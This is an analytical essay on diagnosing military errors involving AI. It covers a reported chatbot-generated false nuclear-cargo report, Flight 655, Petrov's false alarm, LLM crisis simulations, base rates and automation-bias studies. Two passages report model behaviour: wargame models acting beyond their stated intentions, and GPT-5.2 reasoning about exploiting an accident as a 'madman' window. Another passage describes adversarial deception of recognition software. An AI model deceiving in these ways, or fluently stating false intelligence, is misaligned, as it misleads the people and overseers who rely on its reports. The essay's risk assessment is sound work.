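To test for misidentification, suppose that the object really had been what it was taken for, and ask whether the action would then have been right. "Right" means right by the acting side's own orders and aims, which the other side's assessors need not share. One explanation for the sinking in the strait was that software had classified B's patrol vessel as a practice hulk. A's navy routinely sinks practice hulks, so under that explanation the action would have been right, and the wrong classification accounts for the eleven deaths. If the action would still have been wrong, something else went wrong too. For example, a crew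 that sinks a ferry after mistaking it for a trawler has misidentified the ferry, but it should not have sunk a trawler either.

An error is a miscommunication if someone had the correct information, or sent the right signal, but it failed to arrive. In another version of the sinking, the patrol vessel radioed that it would not open fire, but translation software dropped the "not", so the supervisor ashore read that it would. A message that arrives but nobody understands also counts, as with Beijing's warnings over Korea in 1950.

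This test needs a limit, because somebody nearly always knows the truth. Every family in the neighbourhood knew that the building in Minab was a school, but their knowledge does not count as a lost message. The analyst's 2019 note does, because it should have appeared in a database that targeting staff relied on.

A miscalculation occurs when the facts were right but the estimate of the rival was wrong. A's command may have known which ship was B's and still let its boats fire on anything within a mile, because it expected B's crews to keep away. A bad outcome does not prove a miscalculation, though. If A's staff put the chance of an approach at 5%, and that was correct, they took a risk they had estimated accurately and were unlucky. They may deserve blame for taking the risk, but better intelligence about B would not have helped them. An assessor therefore needs a written record of the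 estimate from before the event, because people tend to remember the odds differently after a bad outcome.

Sometimes the command also had the facts wrong. The question then is whether the rival would have reacted as expected if the facts had been as the command believed.

B's assessor can begin checking for miscommunication without A's files, because B's own recordings show what its patrol vessel transmitted and on which frequency.

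### How AI produces each error

Recognition software learns from examples and performs poorly on things that don't resemble them. Fudzilla described one military algorithm that was right only about 25% of the time. An official called it a case of "brittle" AI, meaning software that works only within a narrow set of assumptions. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator, traced brittleness to training data with too many images of one type or from one vantage point. Developers of driverless cars can go out and collect more images. Armed forces may have many overhead images but very few from other angles, and they cannot easily get more of a rival's ships in conditions such as fog.

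An enemy can also supply the misleading input on purpose. Armies have used inflatable tanks to draw fire since the Second World War, and a smuggler's ship can broadcast another vessel's name and position. Software creates more ways to deceive. A pattern on a hull may mean nothing to a lookout but change the software's classification, and false shipping records placed online may end up in a chatbot's answer. The deceived side has still misidentified something, but because someone intended the mistake, the record should include both who fired and who arranged the deception.

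Language models add another source of error, the fluently written false report. In June 2025 anonymous accounts on X misread flight-tracking data and announced that a Chinese cargo plane had switched off its transponder and flown secretly to Iran. Some major media outlets picked up the story, and several chatbots then repeated it, according to NewsGuard's *False Claim that China is Supporting Iran in the War*. It was the most widely repeated falsehood in an audit by NewsGuard (2025), in which 94 of 330 answers from 11 chatbots contained false information. Chatbots have improved since, but their quality had little to do with why the story spread. China and Iran are partners, so a secret delivery sounded likely, and people seldom check a claim they already half expect.

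Analysts may check a report even less when a machine has written it well. According to Defense One (2026), Wharton researchers found that people scrutinise language models' answers less and less, and sometimes rely on an answer they know to be wrong. A Princeton paper found that chatbots give users false confidence by tending to agree with them. Both studies concern chatbot users in general, so we can only guess how far the results apply to trained intelligence analysts, who have more practice at doubting their sources but less time to do it.

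In the typical AI miscommunication, a caveat gets lost. Suppose an analyst writes that a ship's manifest lists drums of an unnamed powder "which could have a nuclear use". A summary shortens this to "possible nuclear materials", and a briefing slide then shortens it to "nuclear materials". Each cut is acceptable on its own, but the officer reading the slide does not know that the analyst's evidence was thin. Human staff have always lost caveats this way, but a language model that condenses hundreds of reports a day has many more chances to lose them, and it leaves no colleague who remembers the original wording.

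AI contributes to a miscalculation when staff ask a model how a rival will react and the answer is wrong. The model has no more access to the rival's private deliberations than the staff do. It bases its answer on writing about earlier crises, and the answer will read just as smoothly even if the present rival is unlike the earlier ones.

### The Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) describes an incident from spring 2026, during the war with Iran. An intelligence report circulated across the US military stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to intercept the ship.

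The report had begun with intelligence from US Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, about the ship's manifest. In Hindustan Times' retelling, an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about this material. The chatbot combined it with public information and secret signals intelligence, meaning intercepted communications and other transmissions, and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put this conclusion into the standard format for intelligence reports, and circulated the result. Aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the intelligence more closely, found that a chatbot had produced it and called off the operation.

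If CNN's sources are right, there was certainly a misidentification. If the ship had carried nuclear components, boarding it would probably have been right by Washington's own aims, since the United States had gone to war vowing to keep Iran from getting nuclear weapons. That explains why a single report could lead to so much.

The second use of AI probably led to a miscommunication too. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* points out that military decision-makers are used to treating the standard format as reliable. The format normally indicates that a trained person has weighed the sources. The analyst knew how the finding had been produced, but the officers planning the boarding apparently did not, though nobody has reported whether the document mentioned the chatbot. It is also unknown whether the chatbot's first answer contained a warning that the reformatting removed.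 TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* lists other unknowns, including what checks the report went through and whether the analyst knew that the interpretation was wrong.

No miscalculation has come to light, though one may have been narrowly avoided. If Americans had boarded the ship, Beijing would have seen an armed seizure on a false charge. Whether that would have been a miscalculation depends on how the planners expected China to respond. If they expected an angry protest and China sent warships, they would have miscalculated. But if they expected a confrontation and thought stopping a nuclear shipment was worth that risk, they may have judged China correctly and been wrong only about the cargo.

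One of CNN's sources said that the report "almost started a war". That is an opinion about how China would have reacted, and one precedent points the other way. In 1993 American officials accused a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. After weeks of dispute Beijing accepted an inspection in a Saudi port, which found none. China was furious, but nobody fired a shot. American intelligence could therefore make this kind of mistake about a Chinese cargo long before chatbots. The precedent is only mildly reassuring, because the dispute did not take place during an American war with Iran and nobody seized the ship by surprise.

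### What rests on anonymous sources

The whole account of the Chinese ship depends on CNN's unnamed sources, and some parts have more support than others. According to Israel National News, which gives the clearest breakdown, four sources told CNN that the military had moved to intercept the ship. Two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said aircraft were airborne. A single source called the report "entirely false" and added the remark about a war.

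Other outlets lost these distinctions within days. Ynet attributed the details about the boarding party and the aircraft to all four sources. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* attributed the two remarks to different people, which makes them look like independent confirmation. The headline of The Times of Israel's *US nearly raided Chinese ship after AI falsely flagged ‘nuclear’ cargo* gave Iran as the cargo's destination, although CNN did not specify where the ship was bound, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). TechRadar's headline described the components as nuclear arms. Errors like these can occur without a chatbot, and an assessor who had read only the retellings would be more confident than CNN's reporting justifies.

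The retellings also differ on how the chatbot got classified material, which affects the diagnosis. In The Indian Express, the analyst fed it a mixture of public and classified material. In Hindustan Times, the chatbot combined public information with secrets held by the government, which could mean that it retrieved the secrets itself. If the analyst supplied the evidence, the analyst could have checked it, but if the software retrieved it, the analyst may never have seen the intercepts behind the conclusion. CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. A public chatbot should have no access to secret databases, so if the software retrieved the secrets, it was presumably a government tool.

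A defence official told The Daily Beast, for its article *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*, that the Pentagon does not comment on specific intelligence reports or alleged operational planning. This is almost no evidence either way, because the Pentagon would say the same whether the story was true or false.

People caught the error before anyone was hurt, but whether the incident counts as a success depends on why they looked again. A safeguard worked, though late, if someone always re-examines the intelligence before troops board a foreign ship, but it was luck if one officer happened to have doubts. CNN's sources also said that no single standard governs how the government verifies the output of its AI tools, which makes it somewhat harder to assume that the check was routine.

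China's public reaction was mild. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quoted Chinese analysts who used the story to argue for working together on AI safety. But they were commenting months later on a boarding that never happened, so their comments are weak evidence of how Beijing would have reacted in the spring if Americans had boarded a Chinese ship.

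### Iran Air Flight 655

In an older and better documented case, a warship's crew misreported what its combat system had correctly recorded. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes, while fighting Iranian gunboats, shot down an Iran Air passenger jet over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system, which tracks aircraft by radar, recorded a plane that was climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but crew members told the captain that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards the ship.

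The US Navy's inquiry attributed this largely to stress and an expectation of attack, which led the crew to distort what they saw without realising it. One operator had also picked up a military code. The inquiry thought it probably came from an aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, the airport the airliner had just left, because the operator's equipment was still querying that spot. The displays made it hard to tell whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The large screens did not show this, so operators had to compare successive numbers on a small readout during a gun battle.

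The Vincennes shootdown clearly meets the test for misidentification, since American rules would have allowed the captain to fire on a fighter diving at the ship. But it also involved two miscommunications. The first was inside the ship, where the system had the correct altitude but the captain was given a false one. The second was between the ship and the aircraft. The Vincennes sent seven warnings on a military emergency frequency, which the airliner could not receive, and three on the civilian emergency frequency. Those three could have been meant for any aircraft in the area, and they gave the plane's speed over the ground, which was about 50 knots more than the speed the pilots saw on their instruments. If the pilots heard these warnings, they had good reason to think the Americans were talking to someone else.

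The captain took the pilots' silence as a sign of hostile aims because he thought they had heard the warnings. Counting this as a separate miscalculation would count the same failure twice, because if the warnings had got through, there would have been no silence to misread.

The obvious lesson from the Chinese ship is to trust software less, while the lesson from Flight 655 would be to look at the screen again and believe it. A quick way to check the original data, whether a manifest or a column of altitudes, would have helped in both cases. The officials in 2026 had time to check, but the airliner was in the air for only about seven minutes.

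### Language models in simulated crises

Neither incident shows much about how AI might misjudge a rival's likely response, and no well-documented real case does either. Researchers have instead used simulated crises, in which language models play governments and choose actions from a list by naming them in their written answers.

An influential early example is *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, a 2024 study by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues. In each simulation, one model played all eight invented nations, choosing from 27 actions over 14 simulated days. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, in scenarios that began with a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyber attack, and ran each simulation ten times. Escalation rose at first in every scenario with every model, no model reduced it over the course of a simulation,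 and in rare cases a nation used nuclear weapons. GPT-4-Base, the only model not trained on human feedback, escalated most. All five models are now obsolete, so the study is mainly useful for its design, which others built on.

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reran the neutral scenario with one small model, Mistral-7B, to test whether simple changes could reduce escalation. One change lowered the "temperature", a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. Others added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800 words. Each action had a score, from −2 for steps such as peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation.

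| Change | Average escalation score per nation | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Summary of research on escalation added to the prompt | Under 1 point lower | 8% |
| Instruction to write down how to balance aims and risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to write down ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

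The unmodified model produced an average of 0.08 nuclear actions per nation in each simulation, or about six across ten runs with eight nations. The model produced none when instructed to consider de-escalation. Elbaum and Panter concluded that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

The reductions are large for such simple changes, but they don't show that the model had become better at judging its rivals. Elbaum and Panter note that the game does not measure whether nations achieved their aims, so a nation that gave in to everything would score well. One model also played all eight nations, and each of them received the new instruction. A staff officer in Washington can add a sentence about de-escalation to a US prompt but not to one in Beijing, and caution that works when every side shares it may be a miscalculation against a rival that doesn't.

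### Payne's nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested foresight more directly. Three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, led rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides acted simultaneously, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. Payne gave each option a value between −95 and 1,000, but the models saw only the descriptions.

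Those values make it possible to measure how far each forecast missed.

| Model | Average size of error | Average of actual minus predicted | Forecasts at least 200 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | −6 | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | +43 | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | −55 | 8% |

On average, GPT-5.2's forecasts of aggression were too low and Gemini's were too high. Claude's average error was close to zero, but this does not show that its forecasts were accurate, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Errors in points are also hard to compare because the steps on the scale are uneven. Conventional actions, from diplomatic protest to all-out war, cover 3 to 100, while single steps near the top are 50 to 150 points apart. An error of 85 points could mean confusing a protest with a full-scale assault, or it could be less than one step between two nuclear threats.

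The errors mattered most when a deadline approached. In one game, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 of 12. In its written assessment, it interpreted GPT-5.2's failure to carry out an earlier nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve, and predicted that GPT-5.2 would choose a nuclear demonstration (worth 250). GPT-5.2 instead chose a strategic nuclear threat (worth 850) and won. This was a miscalculation because Claude understood the state of the game but misjudged its opponent.

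At nuclear levels, Claude's actions went beyond its announcements more than half the time. GPT-5.2 attributed this to poor control, but Claude described it as strategy in its written reasoning. So a model can mistake a deliberate act for a blunder, as well as the reverse.

Payne also built accidents into the games. At the level of "nuclear signalling" (125) and above, the program could replace a model's chosen action with one that was one to three steps higher. The chance was 5, 10 or 15%, depending on whether the model had rated the risk of miscalculation as low, medium or high. Only the affected player was told that the move was unintended, though it could reveal this in a public statement. Accidents occurred in 86% of games, which reflects this rule more than the models' behaviour. At a 10% chance each time, 20 nuclear-level actions would produce at least one accident in about 88% of games.

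The models' written reasoning after an accident sometimes included ways to exploit the opponent's misreading. GPT-5.2's reasoning suggested that an accident had opened a "madman" window, since the other side might now think GPT-5.2 unpredictable. A government might reason the same way, so one that has an accident may not want to explain it.

The accident rule also changes the study's most alarming result. A model's action reached strategic nuclear war three times, but only Gemini chose that option. GPT-5.2 chose 950 in one game and 725 in another, and the rule raised both to 1,000, the level for strategic nuclear war. Some of the paper's footnotes nevertheless describe GPT-5.2 as choosing all-out war. Accidents and choices will be easier to confuse in a war, where no program logs every choice as the study's did.

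In the second of those games, Gemini had predicted an all-out conventional effort, worth 100 points. The outcome was 900 points worse, 625 because Gemini misjudged what GPT-5.2 would choose and 275 because of an accident. The causes of real incidents are rarely this easy to separate, but an assessor would want to separate them in the same way.

### What simulations can tell an assessor

Payne's games reward escalation. The side that takes the more escalatory action gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a side with enough territory wins. This scoring may partly explain why no model chose any of the eight concessions in the whole tournament, a result Payne finds puzzling and somewhat alarming. The scenarios also encourage escalation. In one scenario, the side that hesitates faces annihilation, and a model that treats its briefing as true will act accordingly.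 Payne acknowledges that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so their effect is hard to separate from the rest of the story. The sample is also small, at 21 games.

The opponents in these games were also language models, so Claude's errors in predicting GPT-5.2 do not show how well it would predict the Chinese government. It might do better, because historians have written a great deal about governments, or worse, because governments keep secrets and change their leaders.

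The biggest difference between the simulations and real military use is that the simulated models choose what to do. The American military is not known to have let a model choose its response to a crisis. Staff use models to summarise, draft and suggest, and people then edit, ignore or over-trust the result. A simulation without those people cannot show which they will do. In the case of the Chinese ship, the chatbot is not reported to have given any advice on strategy. It made a mistake about the cargo, and the people who read the report came up with the plan to board.

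Models can give inconsistent advice on escalation, and this finding carries over fairly well to real use because it concerns the answers any user would see. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) put questions from 151 expert-written scenarios to eight models, five times each, with the options in random order, and collected about 380,000 answers. On the escalation questions, a model gave the same answer all five times only 43% of the time. Models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in between 8% and 23% of answers, and seven of the eight did so most often when the state they were advising was North Korea. These questions have no correct answer, so the study cannot show which models misjudge anything. But an officer who asks once and gets a firm recommendation cannot know whether asking again would produce a different one. Asking several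 times takes little effort, and an assessor reconstructing a decision should find out whether anyone asked more than once.

### Recording more than one error

Serious incidents usually contain more than one error because armed forces have checks that catch most single mistakes. Suppose that staff misidentify one target in 100 and reviewers catch 19 out of 20 of these errors. One target in 2,000 then reaches the weapon with the wrong label, and every such case involves both a misidentification and a failed review. Reviews often fail because a message does not arrive. One error can also cause another, as when people who have misidentified a ship go on to misjudge how its owner will respond.

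It is better to record each error separately, with what people believed, what was true, and whether correcting that error alone would have prevented the harm. An investigator who has to choose one label for the whole event will lose most of this information.

| Error | What people believed | What was true | Would correcting it alone have been enough? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese ship: misidentification | The ship carried nuclear components | It carried something else, still undisclosed | Yes | Anonymous sources |
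| Chinese ship: probable miscommunication | The report came from ordinary analysis | A chatbot identified the cargo | Probably, if planners had learned it at the start | Anonymous sources; the report's wording is unknown |
| Flight 655: misidentification | A fighter was attacking | It was an airliner | Yes | Navy inquiry |
| Flight 655: miscommunication aboard ship | The aircraft was descending | It was climbing | Probably | Recorded radar data |
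| Flight 655: miscommunication with the pilots | The pilots were ignoring warnings | They probably never knew the warnings were for them | Perhaps, if they had replied or turned away | Frequencies and wording of the warnings |

The entries should not add up to 100% of the blame. If two errors were both necessary for the harm, correcting either would have prevented it, so there is no right way to split the blame 60/40 between them. An error should have its own entry only if it needs its own remedy. The silence of Flight 655 does not need one, because a warning that reached the pilots would have dealt with it.

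Each entry should also include the evidence that would change it. If the Pentagon released the report on the Chinese ship and it disclosed in its first line that a chatbot had identified the cargo, the probable miscommunication would come off the list. Investigators would then have to ask why officers who had read that line sent aircraft anyway.

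## Estimating capability and accident rates before harm occurs

Analysts can't tell from a single incident how often such incidents happen, but the frequency affects how they interpret it. If B's analysts had worked out in the spring that A's armed boats misclassify a vessel about once a month, they would read the sinking in the strait differently than if they had never seen those boats make a mistake. They need the estimate in advance, because once eleven sailors are dead, people on both sides have reasons to adjust it.

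### What a system can do and how often it errs

An assessor needs to estimate at least two things: what a system can do, and how often the system or its users will harm something they should not. A good result on one is weak evidence about the other. Lewis and Ilachinski (2022) point out in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, a study for the American research organisation CNA, that a precision-guided weapon does not protect civilians whom its users have mistaken for a military target.

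A 2019 raid in Syria shows how much the two figures can differ. While American special forces attacked the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, software from Project Maven, the programme that led to the targeting system used at Minab, detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack on it. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the attack killed two men and blew off the arm of a third, Barakat, who said that they had been driving home from work at an olive press. The US military rejected his claim of harm. Even if Barakat was telling the truth, a test of vehicle detection would count the night as a success, because the software correctly detected a vehicle. Whether the attack was a mistake depended on whether the men inside were hostile, and nobody has reported that the software helped to determine that.

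In a similar civilian case, CNA (2018) cited a study which found that early self-driving cars were five times as likely as ordinary cars to be in a crash, though never at fault. The cars followed the rules of the road but did not anticipate other people's bad driving. They would have passed a test of driving ability despite their high crash rate.

An error rate also needs a unit. A camera that makes only one mistake per 10,000 objects will still average one mistake a day if it classifies 10,000 objects a day.

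A's assessor can get both figures from logs and trials, if A has kept them. B's assessor usually has to start from what A has published, which tends to be about capability. Lewis and Ilachinski mention Chinese research that reported 92% accuracy at identifying American military aircraft on runways. An American analyst can infer from this that the software probably works on clear pictures of parked aircraft. To estimate accidents, the analyst needs to know what the software would do with a picture of an airliner, and the accuracy figure alone doesn't show that.

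### Why most alerts can be wrong

A detector's sensitivity is the share of real targets that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless objects that it flags. To work out what share of alerts are correct, an assessor also needs the base rate, which is the share of real targets among everything the detector examines.

To use invented numbers, suppose a detector with 95% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate examines 10,000 objects, of which 100 are military. It flags 95 of the military objects and 5% of the 9,900 others, which is 495. Only 95 of the 590 alerts are right, or about 16%. With the same detector, the share of correct alerts would be very different if many more or fewer of the objects were military.

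| Military objects among 10,000 | Right alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,750 | 250 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 450 | 68% |
| 100 | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 10 | 9 or 10 | about 500 | 2% |

A manufacturer could honestly advertise the detector as 95% accurate, because it classifies 95% of the objects correctly in every row. Someone who tested it on pictures of half tanks and half tractors would get the result in the first row, and might expect the same in a province with hardly any tanks. If only 100 of the 10,000 objects are military, the false-positive rate would have to fall from one in 20 to about one in 2,000 for 95% of alerts to be right.

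Human review helps, but many errors can still get through. Suppose reviewers throw out nine in ten of the false alerts and wrongly throw out one in ten of the right ones. About 86 right alerts and 50 false ones remain, so more than a third of the approved targets are still wrong. This assumes the reviewers' mistakes are independent of the software's. If they look at the same blurred picture or, as happened at Minab, the same old database entry, they will probably approve many more of the false alerts.

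The 16% applies to a search through everything in an area. If analysts point the detector only at sites they already suspect, the base rate is higher and a larger share of alerts will be correct. An assessor would therefore benefit from finding out whether people use a system to check suspicions or to generate them.

### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, computers at a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He reported a false alarm. He later explained that he expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, that he did not fully trust the new satellite system, and that ground radar showed nothing. He was right, as the satellites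 had picked up sunlight reflected from high clouds.

Petrov was reasoning from base rates, and made-up numbers can show why it worked. Suppose the chance of an American attack on a given night was one in 100,000, and the system always reported a real attack but raised a false alarm one night in 1,000. Only about one alarm in 100 would be real. The alarm reported only a few missiles, which lowers the odds further. If one real attack in 100 would begin with so few, while half of false alarms would report so few, the chance that this alarm was real drops to about one in 5,000.

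Petrov was much less sure, and decades later he put the odds at 50–50. The same calculation gives even odds only if he started out thinking an attack that night was about 5% likely. That seems high, but relations were dreadful. A Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner at the start of the month, killing all 269 people on board. Petrov also had no long record of how often a new system raised false alarms, and there have never been any nuclear missile attacks from which to measure a base rate.

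Petrov's reasoning would make a bad rule, because an attacker who knew that duty officers dismissed small launches could begin with a small one. His case is also well known because he was right, so it is weak evidence that such reasoning is reliable.

### From the test range to the field

People tend to overestimate what error-free tests show. A system that errs 1% of the time will complete 300 trials without an error about once in 20 attempts, so after 300 error-free trials the error rate could still be nearly 1%. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 error-free trials in conditions like those of real use. A later software update may change the rate. CNA expected traditional testing to be unsuited to systems that change over time and recommended developing new methods.

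Conditions in the field are usually worse than those on the test range. According to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), the journalist Katrina Manson wrote in a book about Project Maven that its first generation of models had a detection accuracy below 30% in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times below 10%. The Pentagon reported 60% in 2024, still well short of human analysts. The models have changed since these figures were reported, and no comparable figure for the software used against Iran appears to be public.

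It is also unclear what the old numbers measured. A detection accuracy of 30% could mean the software found three in ten vehicles in a scene, or that three in ten of the things it flagged were vehicles. The first failing would make the software nearly useless, and the second could get people killed, because most of what the software flagged would not be vehicles.

Enemies also adapt. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) describes a test by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which eight Marines tried to get past a system trained to recognise Marines. Some somersaulted, some hid under a cardboard box, and one pretended to be a fir tree. The system detected none of them. Its sensitivity had collapsed even though the software had not changed, because the earlier figure depended partly on Marines walking as they usually do. Developers could retrain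 the system to flag moving cardboard boxes, but it would then also flag civilians carrying boxes.

The same trade-off appears when fighters try to look like civilians. In 2003, according to CNA, Iraqi forces used human shields, misused protected symbols such as the Red Crescent and put equipment in protected places, while the irregular Fedayeen Saddam fought without uniforms. A detector sensitive enough to find such fighters will wrongly flag more civilians. An assessor should therefore treat error rates from one war as only a starting point for the next, particularly if the enemy has had time to study the system.

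### How errors add up over a campaign

A low error rate still produces many errors if a force uses the system often enough. Suppose 0.5% of strikes hit something they should not, and a campaign has 1,000 strikes. The expected number of errors is 0.005 × 1,000 = 5. The chance of no errors is 0.995^1,000, or about 0.7%, so at least one error is about 99% likely.

Real campaigns can be much larger. Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes in Iran, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus. At the invented rate of 0.5%, 13,500 strikes would include about 68 mistaken ones. For a 90% chance of no mistaken strikes, the force would need an error rate below roughly one in 128,000, which no realistic test programme could confirm.

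The calculation treats strikes as independent, but they often aren't. Suppose the 1,000 strikes come in groups of five, each group based on one intelligence file, and 0.5% of the files are wrong. The expected number of mistaken strikes is still five, but the chance of at least one falls from 99% to 63%, because each wrong file leads to five mistaken strikes. Some campaigns will then have no mistaken strikes and others will have many. Commanders could easily take the campaigns without mistakes as proof that the system is safe.

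Software affects the number of strikes as well as the error rate. In March, Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* quoted Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, as saying that some 50 to 100 people had needed six months to plan about 1,000 targets in the Gulf War of 2003. In the new war, by his account, one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. If that person worked 80 hours over the two weeks, each target got less than two and a half minutes. Sankar was promoting his company's product and the comparison is loose, but faster planning can increase the number of mistaken strikes even when the error rate falls. If software halves the error rate and lets a force attack ten times as many targets, the number of mistaken strikes rises fivefold.

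Defenders of the software could argue that faster targeting may reduce total deaths by shortening a war, so neither errors per strike nor total errors is the right measure. That argument needs evidence that the extra strikes shortened the war, and error rates don't show this.

### How often people get it wrong

A machine that errs in 0.5% of strikes might still be an improvement on people working without it. The best-known figure for human error comes from CNA, which found that misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties that US forces inflicted in Afghanistan. In these cases, Lewis and Ilachinski write, troops attacked civilians they believed to be a military target. Military planners had assumed that civilians usually died because they were near a genuine target. CNA's wider work covers about 2,000 incidents from several wars.

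The figure is the share of harm that came from misidentification, though people often quote it as if it showed that soldiers are wrong half the time. An army that misidentified one target in 10,000 and never hit a bystander would have a share of 100%. To compare soldiers with software, an assessor needs to know how many times the soldiers decided whether to fire, including the times they correctly held back, which armies seldom record.

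CNA's cases show that more time would not have prevented every mistake. In Uruzgan province in February 2010, a drone crew watched a group of vehicles for about three and a half hours. The vehicles changed direction several times, stopped so the occupants could pray, and ended up about 12 kilometres from the American troops they were supposedly going to attack. Image analysts had told the crew that children were present, but the troops on the ground never heard this. Helicopters then fired on the vehicles, causing 23 civilian casualties. In Kunar province the following year, soldiers who had been under attack every day for a week mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men. The earlier attacks would not have influenced software, so it might have avoided that mistake, unless its developers had trained it on pictures in which long metal objects were usually rifles.

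Friendly fire gives a more reliable count, because an army knows how many of its own soldiers it has lost. In Iraq in 2003, 19 of 109 American casualties, or 17%, came from friendly fire. In the same campaign, two American pilots saw orange on some vehicles near Basra and wondered whether it was the panels that mark friendly forces. A controller told them that no friendly troops were nearby, so they concluded the orange was rockets and attacked, killing a British soldier.

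Human error rates can also change. Lewis and Ilachinski report that after commanders in Afghanistan revised their guidance on air strikes and checkpoints, civilian harm fell by 20% within a year and kept falling. Harm per operation also fell where it could be measured. The fair comparison for a new system is therefore with well-trained people following good procedures, since a government that can afford the software can also afford the training and procedures.

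### Do people catch the software's mistakes?

In most current arrangements, a person reviews the software's recommendations, so the accident rate depends on how often that person accepts a wrong one. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) studied this with 9,000 adults, 1,000 each from Britain, France, Sweden, Russia, China, Japan, South Korea, Australia and the United States. The Russian and Chinese samples included only city dwellers.

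Respondents learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an adversary's by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds, they completed ten rounds, with seven or ten seconds in each to classify a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human analyst, whether the adviser had been thoroughly tested or was still in testing, and whether the advice was right.

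Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly averse to an algorithm's advice. Those with a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. If operators follow the same pattern, a short introductory course could make them more likely to over-rely on AI than no course at all.

Army cadets did better than the public in a later comparison. In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026, *What is Human in Judgment?*) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 respondents from the earlier 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main results come from the easier rounds, where respondents could check the advice against the picture.

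| | Public (702) | Cadets (236) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Changed their answer to follow wrong AI advice | 9.0% of rounds | 3.9% of rounds |
| "Rejected" right AI advice | 45.1% of rounds | 44.4% of rounds |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The 9.0% and 3.9% understate how common over-reliance was. Judging by the totals of 1,592 and 516 rounds, they are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was right and could not have misled anyone. The last row comes from a statistical model that covers only wrong advice and adjusts for differences such as age and practice scores, so it is the better guide to what happens when the software makes a mistake.

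The rejection figures need even more caution. Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups were far more likely to ignore good advice than to follow bad advice. But the totals suggest that the count includes rounds in which the respondent had already given the right answer and the algorithm agreed, so there was nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer, and many respondents seem likely to have kept their answers because the algorithm agreed with them.

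Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser was well tested, while this made almost no difference to the young people in the public sample. The cadets' response is encouraging, since a good reviewer should consider whether a system has been tested.

It is harder to say whether West Point's training produced these results. The cadets were already better at the task. The public's practice scores were about what guessing would produce, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The gap remained after a statistical adjustment for practice scores. However, the cadets all came from one institution, fewer than half of those invited took part, and ChatGPT was released between the two surveys. Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove the training was responsible.

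A survey task leaves out much of what makes reviewing targets difficult. Nobody dies if a respondent gets it wrong, and the cadets spent a median of 12 minutes on the whole survey, whereas a targeting officer may be in the ninth hour of a shift with a commander waiting. Respondents also wrote down their own answer before seeing the algorithm's, but the reviewers at Minab saw a site already labelled "military", which makes independent judgement much harder. The experiment also could not capture errors of omission, where people fail to act because the software raised no alert.

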